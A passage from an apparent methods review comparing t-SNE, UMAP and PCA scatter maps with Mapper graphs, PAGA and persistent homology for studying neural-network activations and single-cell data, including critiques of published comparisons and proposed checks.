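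In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reproduced these scores but argued that they measure the wrong thing. On t-SNE and UMAP maps, more than 90% of a cell's nearest neighbours had the same cell type, compared with less than 62% for PCA and the elephant. Only 15 to 40% of the neighbours on these maps were the cell's true neighbours, and the rest were often other cells of the same type. Many of the type labels had themselves come from clustering, but a simulation with known types gave the same result.

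Both teams agree that scatter maps distort distances and nobody should use them for measurement. Lause and colleagues recommend using them to form hypotheses, which the analyst then has to check in the full data. That seems the more reasonable conclusion, and it also applies to Mapper graphs.

### Why t-SNE exaggerates clusters

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, explain one source of error mathematically. Adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance between points leaves the t-SNE map unchanged, because the constant cancels:

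$$\frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_k e^{-(d_{ik}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}=\frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_k e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

Suppose points in the same cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 2 apart. The squared distances are 1 and 4. Adding 100 makes them 101 and 104, so the distances become 10.05 and 10.20. The first cloud has two obvious clusters and the second has almost none, but t-SNE can draw exactly the same picture of both. (UMAP has a similar property, because it subtracts the distance to each point's nearest neighbour before it weights the links.)

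A persistence diagram distinguishes the two clouds because the last merger happens at twice the scale of the others in the first cloud, but at a scale only 1.5% larger in the second. In Mapper's clustering step, any joining distance between 1 and 2 separates the clusters in the first cloud, but the distance has to fall between 10.05 and 10.20 in the second.

The same property can be an advantage, because noise in many dimensions also adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. This helps explain why t-SNE drew a clear ring from the noisy circle Damrich's team used. An analyst looking for weak structure in noisy data may therefore prefer the method that removes this constant, though a method that keeps it is better for judging how well separated the clusters are.

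Bergam's team also found that adding a single point at the centre of two high-dimensional clusters made the clusters disappear from the t-SNE map. When all points are nearly equally far apart, a point in the middle is the nearest neighbour of every other point. Persistent homology has a similar weakness, as in the example of the stray point at the centre of the clock face.

t-SNE maps can also misplace distant outliers. t-SNE provably cannot place one point very far from all the others, and in experiments its maps often absorbed outliers into clusters. Mapper with DBSCAN usually leaves outliers out of the graph, so the analyst has to check the list of discarded points. In a persistence diagram, an isolated outlier appears as a component that merges late.

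These are results about genes and artificial data. The theorems apply to activation vectors too, but the measured percentages may not.

### What happens to an activation atlas

The activation atlas averages vectors within small cells of a t-SNE or UMAP map, so it mixes unrelated vectors that the map puts in the same cell. Suppose half the vectors in a cell point one way and the other half point at right angles to them, all with the same length. Their average points 45° away from every vector in the cell. Feature visualisation then generates a picture for that average direction, even though none of the images in the cell produced a vector pointing that way.

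The opposite error, splitting a group across many cells, is harder to notice. If a map scattered the vectors for legs and faces, an atlas built on it would average a few of them with other vectors in each cell, and the group might not appear in any picture.

Rathore and colleagues avoid the map by averaging over Mapper nodes, although those averages can mislead too. Both kinds of display could include a simple warning. If every vector in a cell or node is first scaled to length 1, the average has length

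$$R=\sqrt{\text{average cosine over all pairs}}$$

where the pairs include each vector with itself. A value near 1 means the vectors point the same way. In the example with two perpendicular halves, $R$ is 0.71.

### The leg and face fork

The best-known comparison on activations concerns the fork between legs and faces in layer 4c of InceptionV1. Rathore's team highlighted the fork's vectors on t-SNE and UMAP maps of the layer, and the vectors were scattered across the whole of both maps. A PCA plot of all 300,000 vectors showed no branches or clusters either.

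The earlier PCA plot, in which the two branches point in different directions, included only the fork's vectors. The team then drew the smallest box that contained those vectors, which held about 86,000 vectors in total. In a PCA plot of all the vectors in the box, the fork's vectors separated from those around them. The team takes this as confirmation that the fork is not spurious.

One explanation is that the maps lost a real split. The PCA plot of the whole layer is weak evidence against the fork, because small groups hardly affect it. A fork containing 1% of the vectors would have to lie about ten standard deviations from the centre in some direction to add as much variance along it as a main direction already has. Errors measured in genomics make it plausible that t-SNE and UMAP scattered a group that belongs together.

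The split may also be an artifact of Mapper. The fork starts from a small node, and DBSCAN can divide a sparse region because too few points fall between two groups. Rathore's team found the fork by looking through Mapper graphs of nine layers, then checked it on maps made with one setting each. A structure chosen because it stands out in one method will often look less distinct in another.

The PCA plots are less conclusive than they seem. The plot of the fork alone uses vectors that Mapper had already sorted into two branches, so we should expect to see two directions. Similarly, if we take points spread evenly over a disc and keep only the left and right thirds, a PCA plot of those points shows two clusters, although the original disc has no gap.

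The plot with 86,000 neighbours is better evidence, because the box includes vectors that Mapper had not assigned to either branch. It shows that the fork's vectors differ from their surroundings, but not that they divide in two. The box also contains 29% of the whole cloud, so it isn't a very close neighbourhood. The maps probably scattered a distinctive group of vectors, but it is still unclear whether that group forks.

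Two further checks would settle most of this:

1. For each vector in the fork, count how many of its 20 nearest neighbours in the full space also belong to the fork, and how many of those remain near it on the map. If most true neighbours belong to the fork but end up far away, the map is at fault.
2. Draw new vectors from other positions in the images. Take all those within a ball centred halfway between the two branches and large enough to contain both, and plot them along the line from one branch's average to the other's. A real split should leave a dip between two peaks.

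Nobody seems to have published the reverse test, which would choose separate clusters on a UMAP map and look for them in the Mapper graph. *Genomics Data Analysis via Spectral Shape and Topology* (2022) compares t-SNE and Mapper on gene activity in lung tissue, and its results suggest that each method would miss something. t-SNE separated healthy samples from tumours, while the Mapper graph was a single strand with almost only tumour samples at both ends.

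### One offensive cluster or many pieces

Rair and colleagues present a similar contrast for RoBERTa-Large after fine-tuning on offensive tweets. The offensive tweets form one compact cluster on their UMAP map but are spread over many pieces of the Mapper graph. They conclude that UMAP flattens the real structure and attribute this to a hyperbolic geometry of the vectors, but they do not measure that geometry in their own data.

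The paper's appendix gives evidence for the compact cluster in the form of silhouette scores, which are computed from the vectors, not from the map. The score is 0.83 for the tweets on which all annotators agreed, which means that a typical tweet's average distance to its own class is roughly a sixth of its average distance to the other class. For the tweets on which annotators disagreed most, the score is 0.44, so the classes overlap much more.

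The Mapper settings make fragments more likely, partly because a cluster can consist of just two tweets. The standard HDBSCAN software also doesn't return just one cluster by default, so if a slab contains one even group of tweets, the software either divides the group or discards it as noise. An option changes this behaviour, but Rair's team does not list that option among its settings.

Both readings could be right, since a class can be compact compared with its distance from the other class and still contain smaller groups. The team could test this by generating one smooth artificial blob per class, with the same number of points and the same spread in every direction as the real vectors, and running the same Mapper pipeline on it. If the blobs break into as many pieces as the tweets, the pieces are not evidence about the language model. Until that test is run, the compact reading has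 better support for the clear tweets.

*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares UMAP with Ball Mapper. The points are directions from the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, with about 65,000 directions per layer. In one example, two directions related to music albums are nearest neighbours in the full space. Ball Mapper puts them in the same node, but UMAP misrepresents how close they are.

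Their comparison of whole layers is less conclusive. For a set of everyday concepts, UMAP shows two large clusters in the middle layers, while Ball Mapper shows several smaller ones. But by default, the software shrinks the balls until none contains more than five points. Smaller balls can break a graph into more pieces, so the extra clusters may come from this limit.

### What scatter maps do better

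A scatter map shows every point, so an analyst can spot a mislabeled image, click on it and look at the dots around it. A Mapper graph hides individual points inside nodes and may discard some of them. Scatter maps are also familiar, and the software runs quickly. *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease* describes UMAP as much faster than t-SNE and able to handle considerably larger data sets.

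In scatter maps of very large datasets, the dots cover one another. *scBubbletree* reports this problem for maps of 1.3 million mouse brain cells. Researchers also make mistakes with scatter maps despite their familiarity. According to *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), they commonly interpret the distances between clusters on maps that don't preserve those distances, and often use PCA to identify clusters although it is poorly suited to that task.

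UMAP's neighbour graph also comes from the full space, and it can contain loops and branches. Random walks on such graphs recovered loops in the noisy-circle experiments. Rathore's team therefore goes too far in arguing that the graph preserves connections only approximately within small patches and does not capture loops or branches. But nobody can read a graph with 300,000 nodes without a summary. Much of the distortion occurs when UMAP flattens the graph, so a fair test of Mapper would also compare it with other ways of summarising the same neighbour graph.

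### Other methods that work in the full space

F. Alexander Wolf and colleagues introduced PAGA (partition-based graph abstraction) in 2019 to summarise single-cell data as a graph. The method links each point to its nearest neighbours, divides the neighbour graph into tightly connected clusters, and draws one node per cluster. The strength of an edge depends on how many links run between two clusters compared with the number expected by chance.

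Suppose 10,000 points each have links to 15 neighbours, and two of the clusters contain 1,000 points each. If the links went to random points, about 3,000 would run between these two clusters, 1,500 in each direction. If the data have only 300, the edge between the clusters has a strength of 300/3,000, or 0.1. Mapper has no such baseline and draws an edge whenever two clusters share at least one point.

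PAGA needs no lens, but the analyst has to choose the number of neighbours and how finely to divide the graph. Each point belongs to only one cluster, so PAGA cuts a continuous strand at somewhat arbitrary places. PAGA would be a natural way to check a fork in a Mapper graph of activation vectors. If the trunk has strong edges to both branches and the branches have almost no links to each other, the fork does not depend on sorting vectors by length.

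Hierarchical clustering records the scales at which groups merge, but it cannot show a fork in a connected shape. A densely sampled Y and a densely sampled line both form one cluster at a short distance. Persistent homology with the Vietoris–Rips complex has the same limitation, because neither shape has a loop.

*DRtool* (2025) uses the minimum spanning tree of the full data to check clusters seen on a t-SNE or UMAP map. This is a good choice when the only question is whether two clusters are really separate, because it avoids most of Mapper's settings.

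| Method | Shows single points | Keeps distances | Can show forks | Can show loops | Main choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA map | yes | partly | if the plane contains them | if the plane contains them | scaling of the units |
| t-SNE or UMAP map | yes | only roughly, between near points | sometimes | sometimes | number of neighbours |
| Hierarchical clustering | yes | scales of mergers | no | no | distance, merging rule |
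| PAGA | no | no | yes | yes | neighbours, fineness of clusters |
| Mapper | no | no | yes | some | lens, intervals, overlap, clustering |
| Persistent homology | no | scales of features | no | yes | distance, subsample |

### User studies and benchmarks

No published controlled study appears to have tested whether people understand activations better with Mapper graphs than with scatter maps. The trials of Mapper software described earlier, with five and six researchers, had no comparison group that used a scatter map.

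The closest experiment tested hierarchical clustering. *DendroMap* (2022) displays images as nested rectangles, grouped by the activation vectors of a ResNet-50. Twenty students with some machine learning training completed seven tasks with each of two tools, DendroMap and a t-SNE map that arranges the images on a grid. Completion times did not differ significantly on any task.

In one task, participants had to sort 40 classes into four groups that covered every class without overlapping. Their groups covered 82% of the classes with DendroMap and 73% with the t-SNE grid, but the $p$-value was 0.089, so the difference could be due to chance. The groups also overlapped slightly more with DendroMap, with an overlap score of 0.13 against 0.07 for the t-SNE grid. If Mapper graphs help people much more than this, the effect should be easy to detect with a similar number of participants.

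Mapper graphs may be hard to understand. In *A Comparative Study of the Perceptual Sensitivity of Topological Visualizations* (2023), many participants said they had difficulty understanding Reeb graphs, which Mapper graphs approximate.

Benchmarks with known structure also lack a comparison with scatter maps. Sen and colleagues tested variants of Mapper on artificial shapes, but not t-SNE or UMAP. They also found that a known shape may not have a single correct answer. Their rolled-up sheet has one hole, but persistent homology found two loops in all 20 random subsamples because the roll also forms a loop in ordinary space, so they accept either one or two loops as correct.

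A useful benchmark would hide forks and loops of known size in some real activation clouds and leave others unchanged. Analysts using Mapper, PAGA or UMAP would report what they found without knowing which clouds had been altered. Counting false alarms would matter as much as counting discoveries, because most published comparisons start with a structure that one method has already found.

### Choosing and combining them

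A scatter map is the best first look at a layer. It quickly reveals swapped labels, duplicate inputs and unusually large groups. Distances in the full space or a merge tree show how well two classes are separated, which the white space on a t-SNE or UMAP map does not. Mapper and PAGA are more useful for checking whether two groups connect through intermediate cases, and persistent homology is more useful for testing whether a ring on a map is also a loop in the full space.

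Several tools combine a map with a summary computed in the full space. Athreya and Rosen plot the points with PCA and draw outlines around clusters that they found using the full distances. If two outlines overlap, the projection has hidden a gap. The tool from Yan and colleagues can place each Ball Mapper node at the average UMAP position of its points, so a long edge shows where UMAP has pulled neighbours apart. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* presents software that marks distorted distances on the map.

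UMAP coordinates can also serve as a Mapper lens, and Rair's team included them among its two-coordinate lenses. Mapper can separate unrelated points that UMAP puts side by side, because it clusters in the full space, but it can't reconnect true neighbours that UMAP moves to opposite sides of the map, because they fall into different slabs and are never compared. *Homology-Preserving Dimensionality Reduction via Adaptive Mapper and Landmark Isomap* (2026) instead uses Mapper to help produce a low-dimensional map that preserves topological features.

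Researchers could report what share of each point's true neighbours a scatter map or Mapper graph keeps together. For a scatter map, this is the share of a point's 20 nearest neighbours in the full activation space that are still among its 20 nearest on the map. For a Mapper graph, it is the share of those 20 neighbours that are in the same node as the point or in a node joined to it, compared with the share for randomly chosen points. Without this comparison, a graph that put every point in one node would get a perfect score.
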